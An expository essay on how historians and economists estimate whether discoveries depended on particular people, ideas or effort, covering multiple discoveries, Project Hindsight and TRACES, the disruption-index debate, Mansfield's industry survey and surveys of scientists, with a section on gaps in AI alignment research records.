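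Now suppose that one researcher has just found the answer, and a historian asks what would have happened without her. If the other 49 have made no lasting progress, they still need another 4.08 years on average. Her impact is therefore about four years. The two figures are consistent, since each researcher has a one in fifty chance of being the person who saves the field four years, and a fiftieth of 4.08 years is about a month. But only the smaller figure is any use to a funder who is deciding whether to hire one more researcher. Histories of successful discoverers yield the larger one. (If the other 49 had been making steady progress, the winner's impact would be less than four years.)

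In this example, doubling the number of researchers would cut the expected wait from four years to two. A hint that doubled each researcher's chance of having the lucky thought would do the same. We can't tell which option is better from the fact that the researchers are replaceable, because that depends on what hints and researchers cost.

Historical multiples have the same ambiguity. When two teams make a discovery soon after a new instrument becomes available, the lack of that instrument had probably been holding the field back. When two people have the same insight after decades of failed attempts by others, the idea was probably scarce, even though neither person was indispensable. DanNet makes it likely that another group would soon have produced a similar result if the Toronto group hadn't built AlexNet, but it doesn't show whether both groups owed their success more to cheap GPUs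 or to an unfashionable belief in neural networks.

### How often chance alone produces singletons

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested that multiples might follow a *Poisson distribution*, the standard model for counting rare independent events. Suppose 100 researchers each have a 1% chance of finding a certain result within some period, and none of them hears about the others' success. The expected number of discoveries is 1, though the actual number may be zero, one or several. If the mean is μ, the probability of exactly k discoveries is

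$$P(k) = \frac{\mu^k e^{-\mu}}{k!}$$

With a mean of 1, the model predicts the following for 1,000 potential results:

| Independent discoveries | Results out of 1,000 | Share of the results found at all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | – |
| One | 368 | 58% |
| Two | 184 | 29% |
| Three | 61 | 10% |
| Four or more | 19 | 3% |

In this model, about 58% of the results that anyone finds are singletons, even though all the researchers are equally able and all the results are equally hard. A singleton is therefore weak evidence that a discovery needed a unique mind. It can still have a large counterfactual impact, even if its discoverer was just lucky, because nobody else in the model would have found the result during the rest of the period.

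The strength of the evidence depends on the alternative. Suppose that hard results have a mean of 0.1. About 95% of the hard results that anyone finds are singletons, compared with 58% of the easy ones, so learning that a result is a singleton multiplies the odds that it was hard by only about 1.6. A historian who began at 50% should move to 62%. Learning that the result is a multiple multiplies the odds that it was easy by about 8.5, which should move the historian from 50% to 89%. One well-documented rival is therefore much stronger evidence than the absence of any known rival.

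In *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of his paper summaries, Simonton reports that the Poisson model predicts nearly all the variation in how many discoverers each multiple had, in both Merton's list and Ogburn and Thomas's. He concluded that discoveries are so improbable that a large proportion of potential ones fail altogether, and that luck plays a major part in the rest. This fits neither Merton's view nor the view that discoveries depend on genius. In a later study of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, the chance theory did best, followed by the theory that discoveries come when the times are ripe.

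The fit is less impressive than it sounds. No list can include results that nobody found, so the number in the table's first row is an inference from the other rows. The model also underpredicts discoveries that many people made. With a mean of 1, it predicts fewer than one discovery with six or more discoverers in a list of 264 multiples. Li and colleagues find more large groups of discoverers than a Poisson model predicts in their own data, Merton's list, Simonton's list of 1,434 multiples and a database of protein structures. This doesn't necessarily contradict Simonton's finding, because a model can predict the common small groups well while underpredicting the rare large ones.

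Large groups of discoverers would appear if some problems are far easier than others or attract far more people, or if discoverers influence one another. In any of these cases, a historian can learn little about a particular discovery from a single mean for all of science. Li and colleagues still side with Merton and conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable. That seems too strong, because the number of discoverers per multiple doesn't show what share of breakthroughs had only one discoverer.

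### Measuring how often rivals were close

A better way to find that share is to start from all the work in a field. Clancy reviews several attempts. In 1966 Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academic scientists and mathematicians, and 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers. More usefully, 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If the respondents were on average halfway through their projects, the risk of being beaten at some point during a project was about 2.5%.

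The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a similar rate in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Before publishing, researchers normally deposit their finished model in the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it confidential until the paper appears. Hill and Stein could use these deposits to see when two teams had independently done the same work. From 1999 to 2017, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discovery, counting closely related proteins as the same. This method partly solves the problem of rivals who stop, but it still misses teams that gave up before depositing anything. Most teams that came second still published, and their papers got only about 20% fewer citations than the winners'.

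Clancy uses these rates to estimate how long it would take someone else to make an abandoned discovery. Suppose a researcher drops a one-year project, and each year afterward there is a 2–3% chance that someone else publishes the result. The probability that it is still unpublished after twenty years is 0.98²⁰ = 67% at the 2% rate and 0.97²⁰ = 54% at the 3% rate. If the 2–3% chance is instead spread over a two-year project, the probability rises to 74–82%. On these figures, nobody else would publish most abandoned results within two decades, which is nearly the opposite of what Merton expected.

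This may overstate the delay. Researchers avoid problems they know others are working on, so an abandoned problem may attract somebody who had stayed away. The yearly chance of discovery may also rise as related knowledge accumulates, though Clancy notes it could fall if the field moves on.

The calculation also treats all results alike, but more teams seem to compete for important ones. Papers on proteins with multiple discoverers got an average of 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the others. Competition might itself attract attention, so Hill and Stein predicted each protein's citations from facts available before anyone started work, such as whether it occurs in humans. Proteins with higher predicted citations attracted more teams, and the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If an important result has a 10%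 chance of being discovered each year, the chance that it is still undiscovered after twenty years is only 12%.

Clancy concludes that the central discoveries of science would probably have been made by someone else, but that more peripheral ones might not have been. The discoveries most likely to be missed are those that are "important in retrospect but not in prospect", because few people look for them. This conclusion fits structural biology well, where researchers can list the targets in advance. It is harder to apply to fields where formulating the problem is a large part of the work.

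### Separations, deaths and twins

The closest thing to running history twice is when a war splits science into communities that cannot easily learn from each other. After the First World War began, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose study Clancy describes, compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found that their subjects became less similar each year until the war ended. This suggests that discoveries are not inevitable in the short run, since if they were, the two sides should have kept working on much the same things.

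During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole subfields that Americans had hardly touched. When the barriers between them fell, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis got help from a Soviet colleague with a problem that had stumped him for twenty years. But the total output of American mathematicians and the citations to their papers changed little after the Soviet Union collapsed. Perhaps the most important Soviet results had already reached the Americans, or the Americans had found them independently. A much better test would be to count how many of the leading Soviet results Americans also found independently, but nobody seems to have done this.

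Studies of scientists who died early come closer to showing what happens when one person is removed. The economist Pierre Azoulay and his co-authors compared the collaborators and fields of eminent life scientists who died while still active with those of similar scientists who lived. They found that collaborators published less after a death, while outsiders moved into the dead scientist's field and produced some highly cited work there. So an eminent scientist can be hard for collaborators to replace and still hold newcomers back. But these studies measure the effect of losing what the scientists would have gone on to do. Their famous discoveries were already published, so the deaths cannot show how much later others would have made them.

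Michaël Bikard identified likely twin papers by searching for pairs that authors often cite together inside the same brackets. He found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The papers in a pair have similar wording, appeared at about the same time and often ran back to back in the same journal issue, which suggests that most pairs are genuine twins. Clancy warns against using them to calculate how common multiples are, because the search can detect a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and the full text of at least three papers citing both is available.

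Twin discoveries are more useful as matched pairs. When two teams make the same discovery at different institutions or with different budgets, a researcher can hold the idea roughly constant and compare everything else. If the paper from the better-known institution gets more use, the discovery itself cannot explain the difference. But both teams succeeded, so the pairs provide no information about teams that had the idea but lacked the means to carry it out.

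### How people argue about singletons

In 2024, contributors to an online forum collected discoveries they thought nobody else had been close to making. A leading candidate was Claude Shannon's information theory, which gives the maximum rate at which any channel can carry messages. *Leading The Parade* applies the steps above to argue for it. The closest earlier work, by Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley, was about twenty years old. Nobody had made much progress since, and no new tool or data had made the work easier. The essay therefore estimates that the core ideas would have taken decades without Shannon.

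Someone on the forum objected that ideas spread quickly in Shannon's day, so a rival only slightly behind would have had no chance to publish. This weakens the inference that no one else was close because no one else published, though it isn't evidence that such a rival existed. The long gap after Nyquist and Hartley seems to be stronger evidence that no one else was close.

There was more disagreement about how much special relativity depended on Einstein. Those who thought it depended heavily on him argued that Lorentz and Poincaré had the mathematics for years without seeing what it meant. An opponent quoted Einstein's opinion that the theory was "ripe for discovery in 1905". Another thought that earlier experiments had ruled out the alternatives, but admitted that this might be hindsight bias. The argument for Einstein's importance held up better for general relativity, because the only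 people who came close, Gunnar Nordström and David Hilbert, were building on his earlier work.

Some entries failed once somebody showed that other people would probably have made the same discovery soon. Edward Lorenz noticed chaos, the extreme sensitivity of some systems to small changes, while running a weather simulation in 1961. A contributor pointed out that far more people were running simulations by 1970, so somebody else would soon have noticed it, and the person who had listed the entry agreed. The discovery of faint radiation left over from the early universe also failed as an example, because a group at Princeton was already preparing to look for it.

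In the most instructive entry, a minor one, a contributor nominated a 2021 paper by Robin Hanson and colleagues that models how alien civilisations might spread through space. Another contributor posted his own rough draft from 2016, which had bounds on some of the same quantities. He had never finished it because he thought the result wasn't significant enough and nobody he talked to was interested. He said the 2021 paper was more detailed, so this was at most a partial case of multiple discovery. But a historian working only from publications would have found no rival work.

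One nominated discovery, logical induction, came from Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on AI alignment. It is a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The nominator judged that nobody else had been close, citing the paper's thorough discussion of earlier work and his own initial disbelief that such a method could exist. Those are reasonable grounds for a guess, but they would carry more weight if somebody had also asked the few other people working on the problem about their unpublished work.

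## Time lags and citation records

To judge what would have happened without a discovery, a historian has to guess how long others would have taken to make it. Dates and reference lists are easier to check. They can show when each ingredient of an advance became available, how long people took to combine the ingredients, and which earlier work they cited.

Two lags matter here: the time from the last prerequisite to the discovery, and the time from the discovery to its use. The history of scurvy, a disease caused by lack of vitamin C, includes both. Scurvy struck Vasco da Gama's crew in 1498, on one of the first very long ocean voyages. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind compared six treatments on twelve sick sailors and found that oranges and lemons worked best. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice throughout the fleet in 1795. The first lag was 249 years, because sailors already had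 the disease and access to the fruit in 1498, and the second was 48 years.

A long wait before a discovery may mean that nobody had the right idea, but that can't explain a long wait between the discovery and its use. The discovery may be expensive to apply, people may not believe it, or it may still need work. For example, Lind's own recipe for preserving citrus juice involved heating it, which destroyed much of the vitamin C.

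### When a long wait points to a missing idea

The argument from lags works by elimination. If every tool and material an advance needed had existed for decades, and anyone could have tested the idea cheaply, then the field didn't lack tools or money, so it must have lacked the idea. Scurvy seems to fit, since Lind needed only some fruit and a dozen patients. AlexNet looks like the opposite case. The ImageNet contest made a large set of labelled photographs available in 2010, and AlexNet won only two years later, which suggests that the field had lacked resources.

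Nobody can be sure of having listed every prerequisite, which is one weakness of the argument. Suppose a historian considers three explanations for a 30-year wait. In the first, the idea was obvious, and each year there was a 20% chance that somebody would try it. In the second, the idea was scarce, and the chance was 2% a year. In the third, the idea was obvious, but an unnoticed prerequisite was missing until year 28.

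| Explanation | Probability before knowing the lag | Chance of waiting at least 30 years | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious idea, nothing missing | 45% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Scarce idea, nothing missing | 45% | 55% | 79% |
| Obvious idea, hidden prerequisite | 10% | 64% | 21% |

The long wait practically rules out the first explanation but barely helps to choose between the other two. It only lowers the odds of a scarce idea over a hidden prerequisite from 4.5:1 to 3.8:1. To tell these two apart, the historian needs evidence about the prerequisites themselves, such as a written record of why an early attempt failed.

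People may also have taken little interest in the problem. If 100 researchers each have a 0.2% chance a year of thinking of an idea, the chance that at least one of them will is about 18% a year. With ten researchers it's about 2%. The idea is equally hard in both cases, but it will usually take much longer to appear in the smaller field. An idea that took little work to test therefore doesn't show that effort was plentiful, because most of the effort may have been needed to get enough people thinking about the problem.

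It can also be hard to say when an idea began. In 1601 James Lancaster, commanding a fleet bound for the East Indies, gave lemon juice to the crew of his own ship, and they stayed much healthier than the crews of the others. If the discovery dates from his voyage, the first lag shrinks from 249 years to 103 and the second grows from 48 to 194. The idea was then available for most of the period, while the Navy lacked proof, interest or a reliable supply of juice. The discovery can also reasonably be dated to Lind, because he had evidence that the remedy worked and Lancaster had only the remedy. The length of each lag therefore depends on whether the historian is dating the proposal or the proof.

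### Project Hindsight

The largest attempt to determine when the ingredients of advances originated was a US Department of Defense study. The department had spent about $10 billion on research in science and technology since the Second World War, and its officials wanted to know what they had gained. In July 1965 Harold Brown, the director of defense research and engineering, ordered the study under Colonel Raymond Isenson. Its final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covers 20 weapons and other military systems, including missiles, torpedoes, sea mines, a howitzer, a cargo aircraft and a navigation satellite.

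Teams of government scientists and engineers looked for science or technology that each system used and its predecessor did not, and asked the developers where it came from. Then they interviewed the people the developers named, asked the same question, and continued until they reached whoever had the idea first. Each team had about three months.

The teams documented 710 "research or exploratory development events", each consisting of a novel idea and the work of first examining or testing it. An idea counted as novel if the people around its originator thought it was. The teams classed an event as science if it concerned mathematics or natural phenomena, and as technology if it involved developing a new material or showing that an untried concept could perform some function.

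By this count, 91% of the events were technology and 9% were science. Isenson also separated undirected research, which aims to extend knowledge, from directed research, which starts from a practical problem. In 98% of the science events, the scientist had a practical problem in mind, so one or two of the 710 events were undirected research.

The median time from an event to its use in a weapon's design was nine years for directed science, while some of the undirected research took 20 years or more. These lags run from discovery to use, so they suggest that research aimed at a problem reaches users sooner, but not that it produces more or better ideas.

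The teams also found evidence that prerequisites can go unnoticed. In at least three projects (the Bullpup and Lance missiles and the C-141 cargo aircraft), development began after somebody had given an assurance that the necessary knowledge already existed. The dates of the events show that these assurances were wrong. For example, about 41% of Lance's events happened after its development had started. Isenson's explanation is that designers extrapolate from past experience, and go too far when the system is advanced. Since engineers can overlook this much about a machine they are about to build, a historian listing the prerequisites of somebody else's discovery will probably overlook some too.

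Hindsight's counts have several weaknesses. The teams estimated that they had found about 20% of the relevant events for the C-141 but more than 95% for two of the mines. They studied only systems that worked, although the Navaho missile, which never entered service, had been one of the richest sources of useful technology. The counts also depended on who kept records. The team studying the Minuteman II missile said that companies were happy to supply reports of their contributions, while government laboratories often had neither the records nor the time.

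Every event also counted equally. Isenson defends this by arguing that a transistor would do little good in a missile's computer if the other components were still large, leaky and heavy. The parts did depend on one another, but that is a reason to doubt that any of them has a definite share of the credit. It doesn't show that their shares are equal. The howitzer needed a better way to weld aluminium, which others might have found within a year, while the transistor might have taken them much longer. Counting each as one event hides that difference, and splitting the welding work into two events would have doubled its apparent importance.

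### TRACES

Hindsight's early results alarmed supporters of basic research, and the National Science Foundation, which funds much of that research in the United States, commissioned its own study from the Illinois Institute of Technology. That study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), covers five innovations: magnetic ferrites (ceramics used in early computer memories), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a technique for studying reactive molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas).

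The researchers drew a chart of the main events leading to each innovation and sorted the events into three classes: non-mission research, which sought knowledge without special regard for its application; mission-oriented research, which had a particular application in view; and development and application. Some charts go back to the 1850s. The one for ferrites begins with work on the chemistry of crystals in 1895 and runs through magnetism, ceramics and telecommunications to the first computers to use ferrites, in the early 1950s.

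About 70% of the events were non-mission research, which was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Hindsight had found almost no undirected research.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Part of the reason is how far back each study looked. Hindsight's teams usually stopped at about 1945, or when the older system was developed, though they accepted some scientific events from as early as 1935. Most of their evidence therefore came from a period of about 20 years. In TRACES, 70% of the non-mission events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. A 20-year limit would have removed most of the basic research from its charts.

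But the 20-year limit can't explain the whole disagreement. Suppose the charts contained 100 events, 70 of them non-mission. The limit would leave 30% of those, or 21. If the other 30 events were spread over time like the mission-oriented ones, about 19 would remain. Non-mission research would still make up around half of the remaining events, while in Hindsight the undirected share was well under 1%.

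The choice of innovations probably explains much of the rest. Hindsight compared new weapons with old ones that did roughly the same job, so it did not count any science they had in common. A team comparing Minuteman II with Minuteman I, for example, looked for what had improved the missile, not what had made such missiles possible. Isenson expected a study of the first atomic bomb to look quite different, with a few very important events from physicists such as Einstein and Fermi. The five innovations in TRACES were new kinds of thing, and two of them, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are tools for scientific research. We would expect such innovations to draw heavily on science.

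The studies also classified events differently. Hindsight always classed the development of a new material as technology. In the second study, each group of researchers made these judgements independently, and the group tracing ferrites could class the development of a new material as non-mission research if the people doing the work had no application in mind. Hindsight also included events from after a weapon's development had begun, when most of the work is engineering, whereas the second study stopped when the innovation appeared.

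Each study reached a conclusion that suited its sponsor. The Department of Defense's study found that the department had paid directly for 85% of the events behind its weapons, and the report's preface concludes that the department will keep requesting money for such research. The National Science Foundation's study found that research of the kind the foundation funds came before important inventions. Both studies depended on many decisions that someone with a different interest might have made differently, though this doesn't mean that either was dishonest.

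The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering was more careful about its findings than many people who quoted them. Isenson writes that undirected research has been immensely valuable over 50 years or more, and that nobody can draw valid conclusions about its long-term value from his data. He adds that if the teams had counted each use of Newton's laws or Maxwell's equations, those uses would have far outnumbered the recent events.

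### Basic research is not the same as ideas

The division between basic and mission-oriented research concerns why people did the work. All research needs both ideas and effort, whatever its purpose, so it would be a mistake to read Hindsight as evidence for effort or its rival as evidence for ideas.

Directed research can produce ideas, and undirected research can be valued for its effort. Hindsight contains examples of both. Engineers had trouble extracting information from radar signals, which led to research on the theory of filters and then to better radars. Students often write theses on the properties of some material simply to extend knowledge, and if the publisher of an engineering handbook collects their measurements, the contribution to later technology is mostly careful labour.

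The contributions of ideas and effort cannot be separated using Hindsight's totals, because the study defined each of its 710 events to include both a novel idea and the work of testing it. The report gives some costs, with a median of about $60,000 for a science event and $45,000 for a technology event that the department paid for. But a historian would also need to know how the results would have changed with a larger budget or without the idea, and neither study examined this.

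### Following grants forward

Studies that begin with successful products can't show how often similar research led nowhere. *Project Retrosight* (Wooding, Hanney and colleagues, 2011) avoided this problem by starting with grants. It analysed 29 case studies of research on heart disease and stroke in Australia, Canada and the UK. The grants had been awarded 15 to 20 years earlier, so the researchers could see what had come of them.

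For each grant, the researchers interviewed people, read documents and counted citations. They organised their findings with the Payback Framework, a standard list of the kinds of benefit research can have, from new knowledge to better health care and economic gains. An international panel of experts then rated each grant's impact in each category. According to RAND's *New Report Helps Inform Decisions about How Science Should Be Funded* (2011), clinical research had more effect on society than basic research did over the 15 to 20 years, but less effect on other research. Most of the economic benefit came from a minority of the projects.

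This design clearly improves on Hindsight because it can include disappointing grants. But its window is still limited, which favours clinical research for the same reason that Hindsight's window favoured engineering. Wooding recommends clinical research to funders who want to help patients within that period, and basic research to those who want to build knowledge for the longer term.

RAND also reports no correlation between how much knowledge a project produced and its wider effects. If that is true in general, citation counts are a poor guide to practical value. However, a study of 29 cases would miss a real correlation of 0.3 about two times in three, so the result doesn't rule out a modest relationship. Grants pay for both ideas and effort, so even a perfect record of what each grant led to wouldn't separate the contribution of ideas from that of effort.

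### What a reference records

Citations are much easier to collect than interviews. A reference shows that one paper cites another, but not whether the cited paper supplied an idea or data, was disputed, or was added because a reviewer asked for it. If a paper cites both ImageNet, which took a great deal of labour, and the ReLU, a one-line formula, each counts as one reference.

Much of what researchers rely on never appears in a reference list. Engineers use Newton's laws without citing Newton. Hindsight's teams found that knowledge passed from science to technology, and from there into use, largely through personal contact. A researcher who explained a method in conversation, or a technician who made it work, may get no reference. References also don't record how much time or effort a result took. The AlexNet paper's reference list would look the same whether training the network had taken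 five hours or five years.

The disruption index, which Li and colleagues used to look for multiples, is meant to get more information from citations by measuring whether later authors still cite a paper's sources. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed it in 2017 for patents, and others soon applied it to papers. The index is (Nᵢ − Nⱼ)/(Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ), where Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite only the paper, Nⱼ is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its sources, and Nₖ is the number that cite only its sources. If these numbers are 60, 20 and 20, the index is (60 − 20)/100 = 0.4, so the paper has partly replaced its sources.

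The index measures a change in what later authors cite. Either an idea or effort can cause that change, so a high index isn't evidence of one over the other. A huge new dataset can get a high index because people stop citing the smaller ones it replaced, even if the plan for building it was obvious. A clever improvement to a well-known method can get a low index because people go on citing the original.

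### The argument over declining disruption

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk calculated the index for about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, using citations from the first five years after publication. From 1945 to 2010, the average for papers fell by 92% to 100%, depending on the field. In the physical sciences it fell from 0.36 to about zero. Many readers took this as a sign that science was running out of new ideas.

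Even if the figures are right, that conclusion doesn't follow. Park and his co-authors also found that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant. If 1,000 such papers appear every year while the total grows from 20,000 to a million, their share falls from 5% to 0.1%. The decline is in the number of disruptive papers per paper published, which is closer to a measure of research productivity.

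The figures themselves may be largely wrong. Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that many database entries list no references. If an entry has no references, no later paper can cite them, so Nⱼ and Nₖ are both zero, and a single citation to the entry gives it an index of 1, the maximum. In the example above, losing the reference list would raise the index from 0.4 to 1. Holst and colleagues checked the original documents and found that most did have references, which the databases had failed to record. A plotting error had also left these entries out of the published graphs of the index's distribution, though they remained in the averages.

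Missing references are more common in older records, which can by itself make the index decline. Suppose that entries without references score 1 and papers with recorded references always average 0.05. If 40% of the entries in an early year have no references, the overall average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.43. If that share later drops to 5%, the average falls by more than three quarters, to about 0.10, even though the science hasn't changed. Holst and colleagues found something similar in the real data. When they shuffled the citations at random but kept the entries without references, the decline still appeared.

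In their reply, *Robust evidence for declining disruptiveness* (2025), Park, Leahey and Funk removed the entries without references and still found a statistically significant decline. They also objected that their critics had used a database with nearly three times as many of these entries as the original database. Their reply is a good reason not to call the whole decline an artefact. But with tens of millions of papers, even a very small decline will be statistically significant, so the size of the remaining decline matters more than its significance.

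Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) argue in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* that growing reference lists push the index towards zero. The more references a paper has, the more later papers are likely to cite at least one of them. If Nₖ in the example rises from 20 to 200 for this reason, the index drops from 0.4 to 0.14, even though citations to the paper itself are unchanged. Kim and colleagues showed that simultaneous discoveries also distort the index.

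Together, these objections make the trend's direction somewhat uncertain and its size very uncertain. It seems unwise to use the 2023 figures as evidence that any field has run short of ideas.

### Papers recognised after long neglect

A five-year citation count also misses papers that nobody notices for decades. In *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015), Ke, Ferrara and colleagues measured this delay in 22 million papers. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and added up how far the actual count fell below the line:

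$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\ell_t - c_t}{\max(1, c_t)}$$

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t, ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year, and tₘ is the year with the most citations. A paper with 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 citations in successive years follows the line exactly and scores 0. One with 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8 scores 2 + 4 + 6 = 12. Ke and colleagues found no sharp boundary between neglected papers and ordinary ones, so the famous cases are the extreme end of a continuous range.

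One of their extreme cases is a 1958 paper by William Hummers and Richard Offeman on a way to make graphite oxide. Few people cited it until researchers isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, in 2004. Citations then rose steeply, because graphite oxide is a convenient starting material for making something similar to graphene. The idea had been in print for nearly half a century before researchers had a reason to use it.

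Other papers are neglected because the people who could use them never read them. A lag measured from first publication may therefore start too early, so a historian should also ask when the people able to act on the idea first heard of it.

### The gaps in alignment's record

All of these methods need good records, and the records of AI alignment are unusually patchy. Researchers have published much of their work as posts on two online forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, so Kirchner and colleagues had to collect posts as well as papers to map the field in *Researching Alignment Research* (2022). Bibliographic databases generally leave out such posts, which usually acknowledge earlier work with links instead of formal references.

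A database that omits forum posts can distort the disruption index in the same way as a missing reference list. Suppose a paper builds entirely on forum posts, and 40 later papers cite it, 30 of which also cite one of the posts. If no other papers cite the posts, the index with the posts included is (10 − 30)/40 = −0.5, indicating that the paper mostly developed earlier work. Without the posts, the index would be 1, and the paper would appear to break completely with earlier work.

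Work inside AI companies is harder to recover. A company may keep a useful method secret to protect its lead, or never write up a failure because nobody has time. If a laboratory tried an idea in 2021 and gave up for lack of computing power, and another group published it in 2024, it would appear from the public record that nobody had thought of it until then. The Pentagon expected a similar problem in the 1960s, and used its own staff for Hindsight partly because it thought the laboratories' commercial interests would hinder outside contractors who had to question them.

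The field's history is also short. A study like Retrosight done in 2026 would have to choose grants from 2006 to 2011, when hardly anyone funded alignment research. Papers published since late 2021 don't yet have the five years of citations that Park and his co-authors used. The 2017 RLHF paper does, but few papers in the field are that old.

Short histories also make lags look shorter than they are. Suppose a field has made equal numbers of discoveries that will take 5, 10, 20 and 30 years to be used, so the average lag is about 16 years. If all of them date from ten years ago, a historian can see only the lags of 5 and 10 years, and will calculate an average of 7.5 years. The historian also can't yet distinguish neglected papers that will later matter from those that never will. Citations can't yet provide this missing information, but many of the people who did the work are still in the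 field, and a historian could ask them for old drafts, records of failed experiments and dates.

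## Asking researchers

An investigator can ask researchers what caused a particular advance, what would have happened with less of some input, or what limits their work now. Researchers can answer some of these questions more reliably than others. The people who made an advance know what they had read, which attempts failed and what they were waiting for, though usually not how close a rival was. But nobody has observed what a field would have done with half as many researchers, so answers to that question are estimates. Researchers also know whether their computers sit idle or their best proposals go untested now, but they are guessing when they say how much the missing input would achieve.

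### Products that depended on academic research

*Academic research and industrial innovation* (Mansfield, 1991) examined how much industry relies on universities. Mansfield drew a random sample of 76 major American firms in seven manufacturing industries and asked their top research executives about the products and processes the firms had introduced from 1975 to 1985. He asked what proportion the firm could not have developed without substantial delay (a year or more) if there had been no academic research in the 15 years before the introduction. All 76 firms answered, some only after long negotiation. He also asked how much time had passed between the last academic finding a product needed and the product's first commercial introduction.

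| Industry | Products that needed recent academic research | Processes | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 27% | 29% | 8.8 |
| Instruments | 16% | 2% | 4.2 |
| Metals | 13% | 12% | 9.8 |
| Information processing | 11% | 11% | 7.0 |
| Electrical equipment | 6% | 3% | 5.3 |
| Chemicals | 4% | 2% | 6.8 |
| Oil | 1% | 1% | – |
| Average | 11% | 9% | 7.0 |

The executives said their firms could have developed another 8% of products and 6% of processes without the research, but only with much more time and money. The 15-year limit excludes longer lags, so the seven-year average probably understates how long academic research takes to reach the market.

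The executives thought that, without the research, the products and processes that needed it would have been delayed by an average of at least nine years. If the other products would not have been delayed, the average delay per new product is 0.11 × 9, or about one year. Mansfield warns that such estimates can be badly wrong. If the true delay was three years, the average across all new products falls to about four months.

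Universities get more credit when the question is what a product needed rather than where it was invented. An earlier study found that about 7% of innovations in these industries came from inventions conceived at universities. In drugs, universities may have made 10% or 15% of the discoveries, yet 27% of new products depended on academic research. Mansfield's explanation is that universities often supply an essential finding or instrument, and a firm then makes the invention.

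However, the answers don't separate ideas from effort, because academic research supplies both. One of Mansfield's examples is high-resolution nuclear magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which is used to work out the structure of molecules. It came from research at Stanford and Harvard and became indispensable in many chemical laboratories. A firm that relied on it may have needed the principle, or the years of work that turned the principle into a usable machine. Mansfield also says that the delays would have been long largely because firms had little incentive to do such research themselves. Their scientists might have thought of the same experiments but never got the money to run them.

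Executives may not always recognise when their firms have used academic research. Firms that spent a larger share of their sales revenue on research reported more dependence on universities. On Mansfield's fitted line, a firm spending 1% would report that 9% of its products needed academic research, and a firm spending 5% would report 18%, though the line explains only a tenth of the variation among firms. Mansfield thinks research-intensive firms follow academic work more closely and so use more of it. They may also be better at noticing when they have used it.

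The survey also estimates the effect of removing all academic research at once. Mansfield tentatively puts society's return on all this research at 28% a year, but says existing data cannot show the return on an extra dollar of spending.

### Comparing Nobel prizes

Some surveys ask only how important a discovery was. To find out whether science was slowing down, Collison and Nielsen (2018), in *Science is getting less bang for its buck*, asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries in their own fields. According to UnHerd, the judges in physics were 93 physicists from the world's top departments. Clancy, in *Science is getting harder*, gives the example that a physicist might have to choose between the Compton effect, which helped to show that light behaves like particles, and giant magnetoresistance, which greatly increased the capacity of hard disks.

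Each decade's score is the probability that judges would prefer a randomly chosen discovery from that decade to one from another decade. If judges compared 200 pairs involving the 1920s and chose the 1920s discovery in 130 of them, the decade would score 65%. In physics, the 1910s through the 1930s scored highest, and scores have mostly fallen since. *Science is getting harder* reports that in chemistry and medicine, the second half of the century scored higher than the first, with no clear trend during the second half.

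The comparison stops at the end of the 1980s, because by 2018 only three discoveries from after 1990 had won prizes. Collison and Nielsen think this shortage may itself be a sign that recent work is weaker, but prizes also take longer to arrive than they used to. Before the 1970s, about 90% of awards went to papers from the previous twenty years, and by 2015 that share had fallen to nearly 50%. Either weaker recent work or a more cautious committee could explain the longer delay.

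Rankings like these show which discoveries judges value more, but not by how much. If the typical discoveries of three decades were worth 1, 2 and 3, careful judges would make the same choices as if they were worth 1, 20 and 300. The method also compares only prizewinners, so a decade with many excellent discoveries that won nothing gets no credit for them.

Even a perfect ranking of discoveries by importance would not show why some periods produced better ones. Physicists in the 1920s may have had better ideas, new instruments, or important problems that were easier than the ones left today. A judge can rank the Compton effect first without knowing which of these is true. The claim that science gets less for its money also depends on the separate fact that the number of scientists and their budgets have grown enormously. Together, the rankings and this growth suggest that research productivity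 has fallen.

### AI researchers on their inputs

Katja Grace, John Salvatier and their collaborators asked about inputs directly in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). They told machine learning researchers to imagine that the past decade had gone differently, and to estimate how much less progress in AI capabilities there would have been. Each respondent got a random three of these five questions:

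| Imagined change | Answers | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 71 | 30% |
| Computing hardware becomes 5 times cheaper instead of 20 | 64 | 50% |
| Half as much effort on training datasets | 71 | 40% |
| Half as much funding | 68 | 40% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 59 | 50% |

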